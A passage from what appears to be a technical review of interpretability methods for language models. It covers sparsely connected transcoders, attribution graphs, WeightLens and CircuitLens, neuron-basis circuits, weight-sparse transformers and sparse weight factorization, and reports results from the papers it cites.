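The post *Sparsely-connected Cross-layer Transcoders* describes the strictest version of the idea, in which two features are either always connected or never connected. It combines cross-layer transcoders for the MLPs with SAEs for the attention outputs. Each virtual weight V_ij from feature j to a later feature i has a mask M_ij that is either 0 or 1. Setting aside biases, attention and normalization, the later feature's pre-activation is

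a_i = sum over all earlier features j of M_ij·V_ij·f_j

The masks are trained along with the features, and a penalty pushes them towards 0. The strength of each connection is an ordinary virtual weight of the trained dictionaries, but the data determine which connections remain. A weight between features that are never active together doesn't help in training, so masking should also remove much of the interference described in the previous section.

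The dictionaries run in two modes during training. In the ordinary mode, they take the model's real activations as input. In the sparse mode, each feature receives only what its remaining connections carry, and errors in early layers pass on to later ones. The loss includes the reconstruction error in both modes and a term that keeps the two modes similar. The author keeps the ordinary mode because a network trained only in the sparse mode could produce the right outputs through mechanisms different from the model's.

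The sparse mode still depends on the original model for its attention patterns and normalization divisors. Every feature also receives an unmasked contribution from the vector that enters the first layer. The connection count excludes this contribution, so a feature with few connections may depend on many properties of the token itself.

In tests on Pythia-70M, reconstruction error rose as the number of connections fell. Even with every connection in place, the sparse mode did worse than ordinary dictionaries because reconstruction errors built up from layer to layer. Many features also stopped activating during training. This happened with ordinary training too, which suggests a more basic problem in the setup, but more features were inactive in the sparse mode.

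The author examined the first three working features from each of four dictionaries, in a run with a median of about 100 connections per feature. Eleven of the 12 features had a recognizable pattern, such as capitalized words after "of", countries in news stories or function definitions in code. Their connections also often made sense. The author doubted that these connections gave much more insight than the largest virtual weights of ordinary SAEs, but had not compared the two. He or she expected a clear benefit only with fewer than about 20 connections per feature.

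Some of the remaining density comes from the features themselves. If the dictionary has separate features for elephants, lizards and cats but none for animals, a later feature that responds to any animal needs a connection from each. Hundreds of connections could then represent one simple dependence. One suggested remedy is a dictionary with both general and specific features. But the model may use both kinds of direction, and a dictionary that adds up its active features would then count the shared part twice.

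### Found in the model or imposed on it?

A penalty on connections will usually produce fewer of them, so success at this doesn't by itself show that the model's computation is sparse. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, for example, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train each layer's features to predict the next layer's features, then measure how concentrated the products of decoder and encoder vectors are. In GPT-2 small, a feature's five largest connections to the next layer held 50% of the total, compared with 25% for TopK SAEs and 27% for transcoders. When the features were trained on the same schedule to predict the next layer's activation vector instead, the connections were much less concentrated. The model was the same throughout, so the difference came from the training goal. The researchers point out that the measure also overlaps with that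 goal.

The best evidence that the sparsity comes partly from the models themselves is a control in which Farnik and colleagues repeated their experiment on Pythia models with random weights. The slopes were sparser in the trained models than in the random ones, for both ordinary SAEs and Jacobian SAEs, and the penalty also made a bigger difference in the trained models. If the penalty alone produced the sparsity, one would expect it to make about the same difference in both kinds of model.

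But this comparison counts the slopes above fixed thresholds, so it depends on their scale. Critics point out that if training only multiplied an MLP's output by a small constant, every slope would shrink and the MLP would appear sparser, although its computation had the same structure. Rescaling activations along a single feature's direction could also change the result. Farnik agreed in reply that the comparison needed more data. The check on large and small slopes addresses this problem for the penalty, but not for the comparison between trained and random weights.

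Other results suggest that sparse connections are hard to find in trained language models. *The Local Interaction Basis* (2024) chose new directions for a network's activations so that directions in neighboring layers would interact as little as possible. This worked in toy models, including one trained on modular addition. In GPT-2 small and a small TinyStories model, the interactions remained relatively dense, and the directions were no more interpretable than those from a standard statistical method. The approach did not use a wide dictionary of sparsely active features, so these results don't rule out sparse connections between SAE features.

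The methods can also go wrong in different ways. A Jacobian SAE can choose unhelpful features, but the slopes between them are computed through the real MLP, so they describe something that MLP does, at least on the inputs tested. Training a transcoder can change both the features and the function that connects them, so the transcoder can learn a mechanism that the original network doesn't have. In the toy examples from Olah and from Lange and colleagues, training for sparse activations alone was enough to cause this. A penalty on connections could make it more likely. The similarity between the two modes of a masked transcoder doesn't rule out such a mechanism, because both modes use the same substitute features.

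Trained MLPs probably allow sparser connections between features than random MLPs do, but the features that show this are partly a product of the penalty, and the feature sets with the sparsest connections reproduce the model poorly. The alternative is to make the language model itself sparse. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) does this by training models in which most weights are zero.

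## What do input-dependent methods find that weights do not?

Most of the methods described so far use some text, either to train the features or to decide which connections matter. Input-dependent methods start from the text, so they can identify the connections the model relies on for a particular prompt.

### Patching features

The most direct measurement is activation patching. One chooses a number m that summarizes the model's output, such as log P("are") − log P("is"), and runs the model on "The teacher". One then repeats the run with a single feature's activation replaced by its value on "The teachers". The feature's effect is

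m(run with f set to f_patch) − m(original run)

Without a second prompt to compare with, researchers can set the feature to zero instead. Either way, the measured effect includes every change the feature causes in later MLPs and attention patterns, whereas a virtual weight covers only one direct path.

Patching takes a separate run for each feature. Attribution patching estimates the effects of all features with two forward passes and one backward pass, by multiplying each change in activation by the slope of m:

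(f_patch − f)·(∂m/∂f)

Attribution patching fails when the slope changes between the two values. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the slope at several points between them. In the earlier two-neuron example, the slope of a with respect to x₁ is 0 at the input (2, 0), so attribution patching predicts that removing x₁ changes nothing. But the slope is 0 only as x₁ falls from 2 to 1, and it is −1 from 1 to 0. Multiplying the average slope of −½ by the change of −2 gives the correct effect of +1.

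### Sparse feature circuits

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) applied these estimates to SAE features. They trained SAEs on the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of every layer in Pythia-70M. They kept each SAE's reconstruction error, which was 1–15% of the variance, as an "error node", so that features and errors together reproduce the model exactly. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP and the early residual stream, so they used integrated gradients.

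To score a connection from feature j to feature i, they multiply three numbers:

(change in f_j)·(slope of f_i in f_j)·(slope of m in f_i)

Only the second factor describes the connection itself. The score is also zero if feature j has the same activation on both prompts or if feature i doesn't affect the output being studied, so even a strong connection scores zero if it plays no part in the task.

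Their main test was subject–verb agreement, where the model has to continue "The athlete that the managers like" with "does" and not "do". They measured a circuit's faithfulness by setting everything outside it to its average value. A score of 1 means that the circuit performs as well as the whole model, and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every node averaged. Marks and colleagues later added Gemma-2-2B, using the SAEs from Gemma Scope:

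| Model | Features and errors needed for most of the performance | Neurons needed for half of it | Circuit they examined by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | about 100 | about 1,500 | 86 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B | about 500 | about 50,000 | 223 nodes, faithfulness 0.21 |

The comparison with neurons favors the feature circuits, because a single error node holds an entire vector. Removing the residual-stream error nodes severely disrupted the model, while removing those at MLP and attention outputs did less damage. The circuits small enough to read accounted for only about a fifth of the performance.

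These small circuits still show a sensible mechanism. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb form. Others detect the relative clause and carry the subject's number to the end of the clause.

Marks and colleagues scored only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences contained different words from those used to find the circuit. So even for one grammatical rule, the early part of a circuit depends on the examples.

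A profession classifier trained on biographies of male professors and female nurses could rely on gender. A person judged 55 of the 67 features in its circuit irrelevant to profession, and removing them raised accuracy on a balanced test set from 61.9% to 88.5%. *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuit Finding to Gemma 9B* later replaced the cutoff on estimated effects with a learned mask over features and found smaller circuits.

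### Attribution graphs

Sparse feature circuits estimate connections from gradients through the original MLPs. Ameisen and colleagues avoid this by substituting transcoders for the MLPs. For one prompt, they freeze the attention patterns and normalization divisors at their observed values and add error nodes for whatever the transcoders miss. A feature's pre-activation is then an exact sum:

a_i = bias + (token embeddings) + (errors) + sum over active earlier features j of f_j·c_ij

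Here c_ij combines the direct virtual weight with the paths through the frozen attention heads, all scaled by the frozen normalization. The products f_j·c_ij are the edges of an attribution graph, and one backward pass gives all the edges into a feature. Mazur and colleagues point out that decomposing the pre-activation is also informative when the feature is below its threshold and its activation is zero.

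The sum is exact for the substitute model, but some of its terms are unexplained errors. Shi and colleagues cite a result for an 18-layer model where 39% of the influence from input to output, weighted by path strength, passed through error nodes. The share was 63% with per-layer transcoders of the same total size. *What is the functional role of SAE errors* argues that error nodes are black boxes, which undermine the purpose of looking for interpretable circuits.

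*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) is an open-source library that builds these graphs for models with up to 14 billion parameters. A graphics card with 15 GB of memory is enough for Gemma-2-2B, and anyone can also make graphs on the Neuronpedia website. The library builds each graph to explain the most likely next tokens, prunes it, and lets the user change features to test an interpretation.

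One of their examples is the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is". The graph for Gemma-2-2B contains features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin", which suggests that the model first identifies the state. The researchers multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set features for California to ten times their usual activation. The probability of "Austin" fell from 44% to 9%, and "Sacramento" became the top answer at 30%. This shows that the features can control the answer, but such large changes are weaker evidence of how much the features normally contribute.

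Researchers have since used the library on larger models. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* examines why Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". The graph contains features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet written, which activate other features that promote "an". Amplifying such features had a much weaker effect when the researchers held the model's other features fixed, so the logit weights of the "accountant" features alone don't explain the choice of "an". One could find these features' connections to later features in the weights, but would have to run the model to see that they are active before the word appears.

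Other projects extend the method to images, code and longer text:

- *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) traces prompts in Gemma-3-4b, with people labeling the resulting circuits.
- *CodeCircuit* (2026) applies Circuit Tracer to generated code. To limit memory use, it keeps at most 8,192 feature nodes and skips prompts longer than 550 characters.
- *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) builds graphs over whole conversational turns. In a test with 12 paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each question increased the attribution to the paragraph that it concerned.

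Labeling a graph takes much manual work, which *ADAG* (2026) and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) try to automate.

### What the weights leave out

The weights fix how strongly two features are connected, either directly or through an attention head. A run supplies several things that they cannot:

- Which features are active, and how strongly. This depends on everything the model has computed up to that point.
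- The attention pattern. A softmax makes all the tokens in the prompt compete, so the attention between two tokens also depends on the others.
- The normalization scale, which depends on the whole residual stream at a token.
- Whether a feature reaches its threshold. The threshold is a fixed parameter, but whether one contribution is enough depends on all the others.
- Combinations that need context. The weights list possible contributors one by one, without showing which of them occur together in text.

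Attribution graphs supply these values but explain only some of them. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs often miss features that matter for directing attention, because each edge takes the attention pattern as given. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) calls this a blind spot and suggests that it may explain why some of the paper's interventions, which let attention change, failed.

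### What a single prompt leaves out

A graph normally includes only the features that are active on its prompt, so it misses a feature's other triggers. For example, one feature in layer 21 of Gemma-2-2B is active in text about anatomy and in expressions with dashes, but a graph for a sentence about knees does not show the second trigger.

Rare triggers are hard to find even with a large sample. If a trigger occurs on average once in 100 million tokens, a sample of 24 million tokens has about a 79% chance of missing it. The weights contain the relevant connections whether or not the trigger appears in the sample.

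A single prompt also doesn't reveal the general rule a model follows. Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and their co-authors describe attribution graphs as "execution traces" in a review on Neuronpedia. A graph can show how a model adds 57 and 39, but not directly how it adds numbers in general. It also doesn't readily show why the model didn't give a different answer, because the features that would have produced that answer may be inactive.

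### Why averaging doesn't restore both

Averaging over many prompts covers more triggers but discards which features worked together. Suppose a later feature becomes active when its input exceeds 1.5. In one dataset, feature A contributes 2 on half of the prompts and feature B contributes 2 on the other half, so either is enough. In another dataset, both contribute 1 on every prompt, so both are necessary. Each feature's average contribution is 1 in both datasets, so the averages don't distinguish the two cases.

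Marks and colleagues found a similar mixture in Pythia-70M. They automatically grouped passages in which the model made similar predictions, then computed a circuit for each group. A group in which the next word was "to" looked like a single behavior, but its circuit combined two mechanisms. One promotes "to" after words that can take an infinitive, and the other after the object of a verb or preposition.

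The method of averaging also affects which features look important. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) varies the phrasing of a fact and combines each feature's scores with a power mean:

(average of score^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If a feature scores 1 on each of four phrasings, its mean is 1 for any ρ. A feature that scores 3 on one phrasing and 0 on the rest has a mean of about 0.19 with ρ = ½ but 1.5 with ρ = 2. Setting ρ = ½ favors features that recur, while ρ = 2 favors features with a strong effect on one phrasing. The method also discards any feature that moves in opposite directions on different phrasings, even though it could be part of a rule that depends on context.

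Averages over a dataset, including ERA and TWERA, omit triggers that are missing from the dataset and are hardly affected by very rare ones. Hanna and colleagues say it is still unknown how to combine circuits from several inputs into one coherent mechanism.

### WeightLens

*Circuit Insights*, by Golimblevskaia and colleagues, compares the two approaches directly. It introduces WeightLens, which describes transcoder features mainly from their weights, and CircuitLens, which uses the circuits those features form as the model processes text. The researchers tested WeightLens on transcoders for GPT-2 small, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B.

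WeightLens rests on two assumptions. The first is that a connection is meaningful only if it is much larger than the others. The second is that a token with strong support in the weights should activate the feature in any context, or with no context at all. The method works from the first layer to the last:

1. De-embed the feature's encoder vector and compute its logit weights. Keep tokens with a z-score above 4 in GPT-2 or 4.5 in the other models, where the z-score is the number of standard deviations above the mean.
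2. Compute the virtual weights from every earlier layer. Keep features with a z-score above 3 and add the tokens already found for them to the list of candidates.
3. Run each candidate input token through the model on its own and keep it only if it activates the feature. Then merge different forms of the same word.

The last step is necessary because large weights also arise by chance. If the scores followed a bell curve, the cutoff of 4 would let through one or two of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens by chance. The cutoff of 3 would let through many more chance connections between features, as calculated earlier, and each would add its own list of tokens. These errors would then carry over to later features. A feature for insect larvae, for instance, had a strong connection from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

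WeightLens checks candidate tokens without a dataset, but it runs the model to do so, so only the search for candidates relies on weights alone. The check is also too strict for features that need context. For example, a feature in layer 3 of Gemma is active in Python code that draws plots, and a feature for words such as "plots" connects strongly to it. WeightLens rejects these words because they don't activate the layer 3 feature on their own, but it keeps the unrelated token "receptor", which does activate it.

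### "The team completed all"

Two strong weight-based connections also appear in the circuit traced for this prompt. They lead from a layer-16 feature and a layer-18 feature in Gemma-2-2B to a layer-20 feature that activates on variants of "all".

The layer-20 feature's top de-embedded tokens, such as "Penh", don't activate it. In the attribution graph, the largest contribution is 8.91 from the embedding of "all", followed by 8.03 from the layer-18 feature. These results are compatible because a token can contribute a lot without having the highest de-embedding score in the vocabulary, and the graph also includes paths through attention, which de-embedding leaves out.

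For the layer-18 feature, the weights and the graph agree. Its top tokens include "All", "all" and "ALL", and the embedding of "all" contributes 60.67, far more than anything else. WeightLens can therefore find the right tokens for the layer-20 feature through that feature's connection to the layer-18 feature. The researchers don't claim that these connections appear in every context containing "all".

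### CircuitLens and context

WeightLens found validated descriptions for 58.8% of features in GPT-2, 32.7% in Gemma and 25.4% in Llama. Coverage was lowest in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context, and CircuitLens is meant for such features. It samples 100 passages from across a feature's range of activation and finds the tokens that contributed through attention. It then hides the other tokens and groups passages with similar circuits, and a language model describes each group.

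Tracing the tokens that contribute to a feature can reveal a pattern that the activating words don't show. One layer-12 feature is active on many unrelated nouns. The tokens that contribute to it include "the", "this", "former" and "latter", or an earlier mention of the same thing, so the feature appears to mark references to something already known. CircuitLens can also trace a feature's effect on the tokens that the model generates next. A layer-21 feature that is active on the word "on" and certain verbs helps produce phrases such as "the basis of" and "based on".

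The researchers scored the descriptions with a language model as judge. Clarity measures whether text written from a description activates the feature. Responsiveness measures whether natural text that fits the description does so, and purity whether the feature is active only on such text. The averages over ten layers of Gemma-2-2B are:

| Experiment | Method | Clarity | Responsiveness | Purity |
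|---|---|---|---|---|
| WeightLens | WeightLens | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| WeightLens | Standard descriptions | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, 24 million tokens | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| CircuitLens | The same, plus WeightLens tokens | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.49 |
| CircuitLens | CircuitLens, 2.3 billion tokens | 0.62 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| CircuitLens | Standard descriptions | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

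A language model generates the standard descriptions from strongly activating passages in the larger dataset. Their scores differ between the two experiments, so comparisons between methods are valid only within an experiment.

WeightLens has higher clarity but lower purity than the standard method, as expected if it finds real triggers but misses others. CircuitLens does better than the standard method on the same large dataset, but its scores drop sharply on the small one. Adding the WeightLens tokens reverses part of this drop, so weights can partly make up for missing data.

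A separate score measured whether a description predicts the feature's effect on the output. It averaged only about 0.04 for both WeightLens and the standard method. The researchers suggest that changing a single transcoder feature rarely has a large effect because other features have similar functions.

The groups that CircuitLens finds also depend on its settings. It treated a color feature as a single pattern under one setting, but under a stricter one it separated white clothing from green and black containers and left out a gray mouse. The number of groups is therefore weak evidence of how many mechanisms a feature has.

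### Choosing a method

| | WeightLens | Attribution graph | CircuitLens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Matrix products and one short run per candidate token | One backward pass per feature traced, for each prompt | 5 GPU-hours to process 24 million tokens, then 8 per 1,000 features |
| Coverage | 25–59% of features, without context | Features active on one prompt | Triggers among 100 sampled passages per feature |
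| Reliability | Validated tokens do activate the feature, but others may be missing | Exact for the substitute model with attention frozen; error nodes can be large | Depends on the data, the grouping and the language model |

At CircuitLens's rate, analyzing the inputs of all of the roughly 426,000 features in Gemma's transcoders would take about 3,400 GPU-hours. Tracing 15 generated tokens would more than double that time. WeightLens is therefore the better first choice for labeling a whole dictionary, particularly in the early layers. CircuitLens better suits a smaller set of features that respond to context.

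Explaining why a model gave a particular answer requires an attribution graph, followed by an intervention in the original model. Tracing varied prompts and comparing their graphs before averaging them can show whether a rule holds more generally. Weights are most useful when searching for behavior that the available text doesn't trigger, because they can suggest features to investigate without an example of it. Researchers then have to construct a prompt that activates those features to see whether the connection between them has any effect.

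## Are sparse autoencoder features the right units?

A virtual weight is an exact product of two vectors, but it describes the model only as well as the features it connects. SAE features leave out part of the MLP's output, and a second SAE trained on the same data learns many features that the first did not. Several groups have therefore tried to find circuits without a learned dictionary, using the model's own neurons or its weight matrices.

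### The part of the output that no feature carries

The SAE's error, ε = y − ŷ, also reaches later components. A component that reads the residual stream through r receives r·ε from the error. An attribution graph can include the error as a node because ε is known on a single prompt. A table of virtual weights has no entry for the error, because ε points in a different direction on each token.

In the comparison by Paulo and colleagues, MLP-output SAEs raised the model's loss only slightly, but their errors could still have been large. Lieberum and colleagues found that SAEs left about the same share of variance unexplained at MLP outputs as in the residual stream. If an SAE explains 80% of the variance, its typical error is about 45% (√0.2) as long as the output's typical distance from its mean.

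The share of variance explained can also mislead. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance, but almost all of that variance lay along a single direction, which the SAEs reproduced nearly perfectly. They left 33% of the variance outside that direction unexplained. Across the models tested, this figure ranged from 12% to 33%.

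Wider dictionaries reduce the reconstruction error but may never remove it. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) splits the error into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part that it can't. Only the linearly predictable part shrank as the SAEs grew, and the fitted trend suggests that some error would remain even at very large widths. Training on a single domain also reduces the error. The SAEs in *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) explained about 15–20% more variance than those of Gemma Scope, but their features, and any connections between them, are specific to that domain.

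### A new seed gives new connections

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP in Pythia-160M, each with about 33,000 features. They used the same text in the same order for both, changing only the random starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs and counted a pair as shared if its encoder vectors and its decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of the features were shared. When they compared nine SAEs, about 35% of the features appeared in just one. In Llama 3 8B, two SAEs with 131,000 features on the same MLP shared 30%.

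Pairs of SAEs shared a smaller fraction of their features when their dictionaries were larger, and a larger fraction when they were trained for longer. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations were more stable than TopK SAEs. Features without a counterpart in the other SAE were often interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, while its closest match in the other SAE responded to fragments of words. Each SAE therefore misses some interpretable features. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but doesn't give a complete list of the features the model uses.

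A connection recurs under a new seed only if both of its features do, so connections are less stable than features. If 42% of the features recur in each of two dictionaries at different layers, and stable features are no more likely than others to be connected, only 0.42 × 0.42, or about 18%, of the connections recur. Those connections may also differ in strength. If two matched decoder vectors of length one have a cosine similarity of 0.7, a later component can have a virtual weight of 0 to one and 0.71 to the other.

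Using the same seed for every SAE creates a different risk. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, and Lieberum and colleagues initialized each encoder vector as a copy of its decoder vector. Features with the same index in two SAEs of the same size may therefore have started out strongly connected, and part of that connection could remain if training moved them only a little. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues trained some SAEs at four layers of each model with several seeds, so researchers can check whether a connection reappears with a different seed.

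Instability may matter less than these percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 and measured how often each feature reappeared. The average was about 75%, with most features reappearing in nearly every run or almost none. Removing stable features damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. (The unstable features are active less than half as often, which is why the test removed more of them.)

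The unstable features also span much the same subspace in every run. The SAEs seem to find the same subspace but divide it differently. If so, how strongly a later component reads from the whole subspace could be reproducible even though its weights to the individual features are not. Gerasimov and colleagues also built an SAE from the features that reappeared most often across runs, and after brief training it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one. Their test doesn't cover MLP outputs, and it is more lenient than Paulo and Belrose's because it compares only decoder vectors.

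### Neuron activations instead of MLP outputs

The main argument for a dictionary is that neurons are too tangled to form small circuits. Arora, Wu, Steinhardt and Schwettmann tested this on Llama 3.1 8B in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, using the subject–verb agreement task from the work on sparse feature circuits. They found that circuits of neurons could be as small and faithful as circuits of SAE features.

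Part of the difference from earlier results comes from how neurons are defined. Earlier comparisons, such as the one by Marks and colleagues, treated each entry of the MLP's output vector as a neuron. In this model the output has 4,096 entries, and a single active neuron can change all of them, so one neuron looks like thousands of small contributions. Using the neurons' activations instead made the circuits about 100 times smaller.

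The rest of the gap between neurons and SAE features closed when the researchers switched to scoring each neuron with RelP, which multiplies the change in the neuron's activation by a modified gradient. RelP computes this gradient with the attention patterns, normalization divisors and gate ratios fixed at their values on the prompt. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities, because each factor would otherwise get credit for the whole product. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness. Neurons still needed somewhat larger circuits than SAE features when scored with integrated gradients.

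The result shows that neurons can form small circuits on particular inputs, but it doesn't show that these circuits can be found from the weights, because the frozen values and the connections between neurons both come from a prompt. Neurons are still well suited to weight-based analysis. The dot products of one neuron's output vector with a later neuron's gate and "up" vectors are fixed, and they involve no reconstruction error or dependence on an SAE's seed.

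The researchers also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 important neurons and picked out 23 with clear descriptions, which fell into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name capitals of other states. In most of 50 such questions, changing one "say a capital" neuron made the state the top answer instead of its capital.

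A neuron circuit can still be too large to understand. On the agreement task, keeping faithfulness above 80% required about 100,000 connections among the 1,000 most important neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit has too many neurons to interpret easily, and that good ways to group them are needed.

### Transcoder features that copy neurons

If neurons work this well, some dictionary features may be copies of them. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such copies in 13 open transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They treated each gated neuron as two units, one for each sign of its activation. They called a transcoder feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both had a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of the same unit.

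Few features in the early layers of the Gemma 3 models met this test, but in the late layers the share that did rose from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model. These late-layer features are active far more often than others, so they accounted for 58% of all feature activity in the smallest model and 83% in the largest.

The neuron features also account for most of the similarity between a transcoder and the real MLP. At layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, their Jacobians had a similarity of about 0.3, where 1 is a perfect match. The neuron features alone gave the same score, while all the other features together gave only 0.05. This is a serious problem for connections that involve the other features.

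Shabalin and Piotrowski also trained pairs of transcoders with different seeds at this layer:

| Features in the transcoder | Reappear with another seed | Reappear and match a neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 7,600 |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 9,600 |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,100 |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 12,600 |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 10,500 |

Only about 22,000 features in a million-feature transcoder reappear across runs, compared with 20,480 units in the MLP itself, counting each neuron twice. Many of the other features had hardly moved from their random starting directions, which helps explain why they differ between runs. But a dictionary does find more than neurons, since the table shows that just over half of the features that reappear in the largest transcoder don't closely match any neuron.

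It is unclear what those features are. Some may combine a few neurons, and others may represent directions spread over many. The researchers don't characterize them fully, and they are unsure whether the model uses the interpretable concepts that some of them represent. The Jacobian comparison also covers only small changes around each input, so such features could still predict the effect of larger interventions.

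### Models with few connections

A more radical option is to train the language model itself with few connections. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI did this with small models trained on Python code in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. After every training step, they set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

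They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they removed as many neurons and channels as they could while keeping the loss below a target. A channel is a single entry of the residual stream or of an attention head's vectors. They removed each neuron or channel by replacing it with its average activation. The resulting circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

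The complete circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's output to find the opening mark and copies the second's to predict the closing one. The two neurons and the attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so the researchers are optimistic that someone could have understood this circuit without examples of the task.

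Larger circuits are harder to trace. The model closes nested lists by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. The researchers used this to predict correctly that the model would make mistakes on very long lists, and ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistakes. But the six channels in this circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the researchers think the circuit would be hard to trace without task data.

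Unlike SAEs on MLP outputs, training a weight-sparse model gives circuits made from the model's actual weights, with no reconstruction error. In *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao adds that this approach ensures sparse interactions with no interference weights. However, a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability. The researchers expect that such models will never match the capabilities of frontier models.

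The method also doesn't directly explain an existing model. As a first step toward this, the researchers trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations at each sublayer. When they changed the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change into the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to predict the other mark. But they note that each bridge is a kind of SAE, so translation error is again a problem.

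Jacob Drori's *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026) replicates Gao and colleagues' main results but presents evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect the model's true computation. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that replacing activations with their averages is an imperfect test of faithfulness. This objection applies more to the choice of a small circuit for each task than to the weights, which come directly from the model.

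### What does a single weight do?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, study individual weights without choosing a task. They set one weight to zero, find the tokens where the model's predictions change most, and ask a language model to write a short program that picks out such tokens. They then restore the weight only on the tokens the program picks out. If the program is a good description, this should recover most of the lost performance, and restoring the weight only on the other tokens should recover little.

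They counted a weight as interpretable only if its description held up reliably on ten new samples of text. The shares of nonzero MLP weights that passed were:

| Model | Interpretable weights |
|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

One weight in the code model, for example, matters at the words "import" and "from". A neuron that responds to numbers has nine input weights, and different ones matter for one-, two- and three-digit numbers. So a single weight can have a more specific role than its neuron.

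This gives much finer units than an SAE, but most of the nonzero weights still lack a reliable description. The programs mainly check a token and its neighbors, so they would miss a weight that responds to meaning or to something much earlier in the text. Finding the descriptions also requires running the model on text. The researchers also point out that a description states when a weight matters but not what it computes.

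### Splitting existing weights into sparse factors

Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, look for sparse connections in ordinary models without retraining them. They approximate a weight matrix by the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ A·B

Each column of A and the matching row of B form one unit. The column specifies what the unit reads from the matrix's input, and the row specifies what it writes to the output. The standard version chooses A and B to minimize the average of

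‖hW − hAB‖²

over a sample of real inputs h, with a fixed limit on the number of nonzero entries. This concentrates the accuracy on inputs that the model actually encounters.

When sparse factors replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, a few thousand tokens were enough for a close match, compared with about a million for a transcoder. The circuits for four tasks also needed fewer connections. This measure favors sparse factors because it counts each nonzero entry in a unit's vectors, and almost all the entries in a transcoder feature's vectors are nonzero. However, a control shows that sparsity itself helps, since exact factorizations with dense factors needed more connections than the sparse approximation.

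They also replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small. Errors accumulated, and the loss was 3.90. Retraining only the nonzero entries reduced it to 3.44, about the same as the 3.45 of a sparse model trained from scratch with the same number of weights. The whole procedure used 21 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the sparse model.

The variant that uses no data minimizes ‖W − AB‖² instead. When the factors were allowed a quarter as many nonzero entries as the original matrix, this variant's relative error in the weights was 0.37, compared with 0.42 for the standard version. But the standard version preserved the model's predictions better when the factors were very sparse. The units found without data were useful for finding circuits, although the researchers used task examples to decide which units belonged in each circuit.

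An MLP-output SAE can't provide zero-data units, because its features always come from text. In principle, researchers could compute zero-data units at every step of a model's training to follow how its circuits develop. The method also applies to attention matrices.

However, it factors each matrix separately and leaves the activation function between W_in and W_out in place, so connections across an MLP still depend on the input. Yan and colleagues found that units in the first matrix interact through this nonlinearity, and they warn against treating every unit as independent or as having a single meaning. The units are also only relatively sparse. In GPT-2 small, dividing a budget of half the original matrix's entries among roughly 768 units would leave each unit with about 1,500 connections.

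### What learned features still offer

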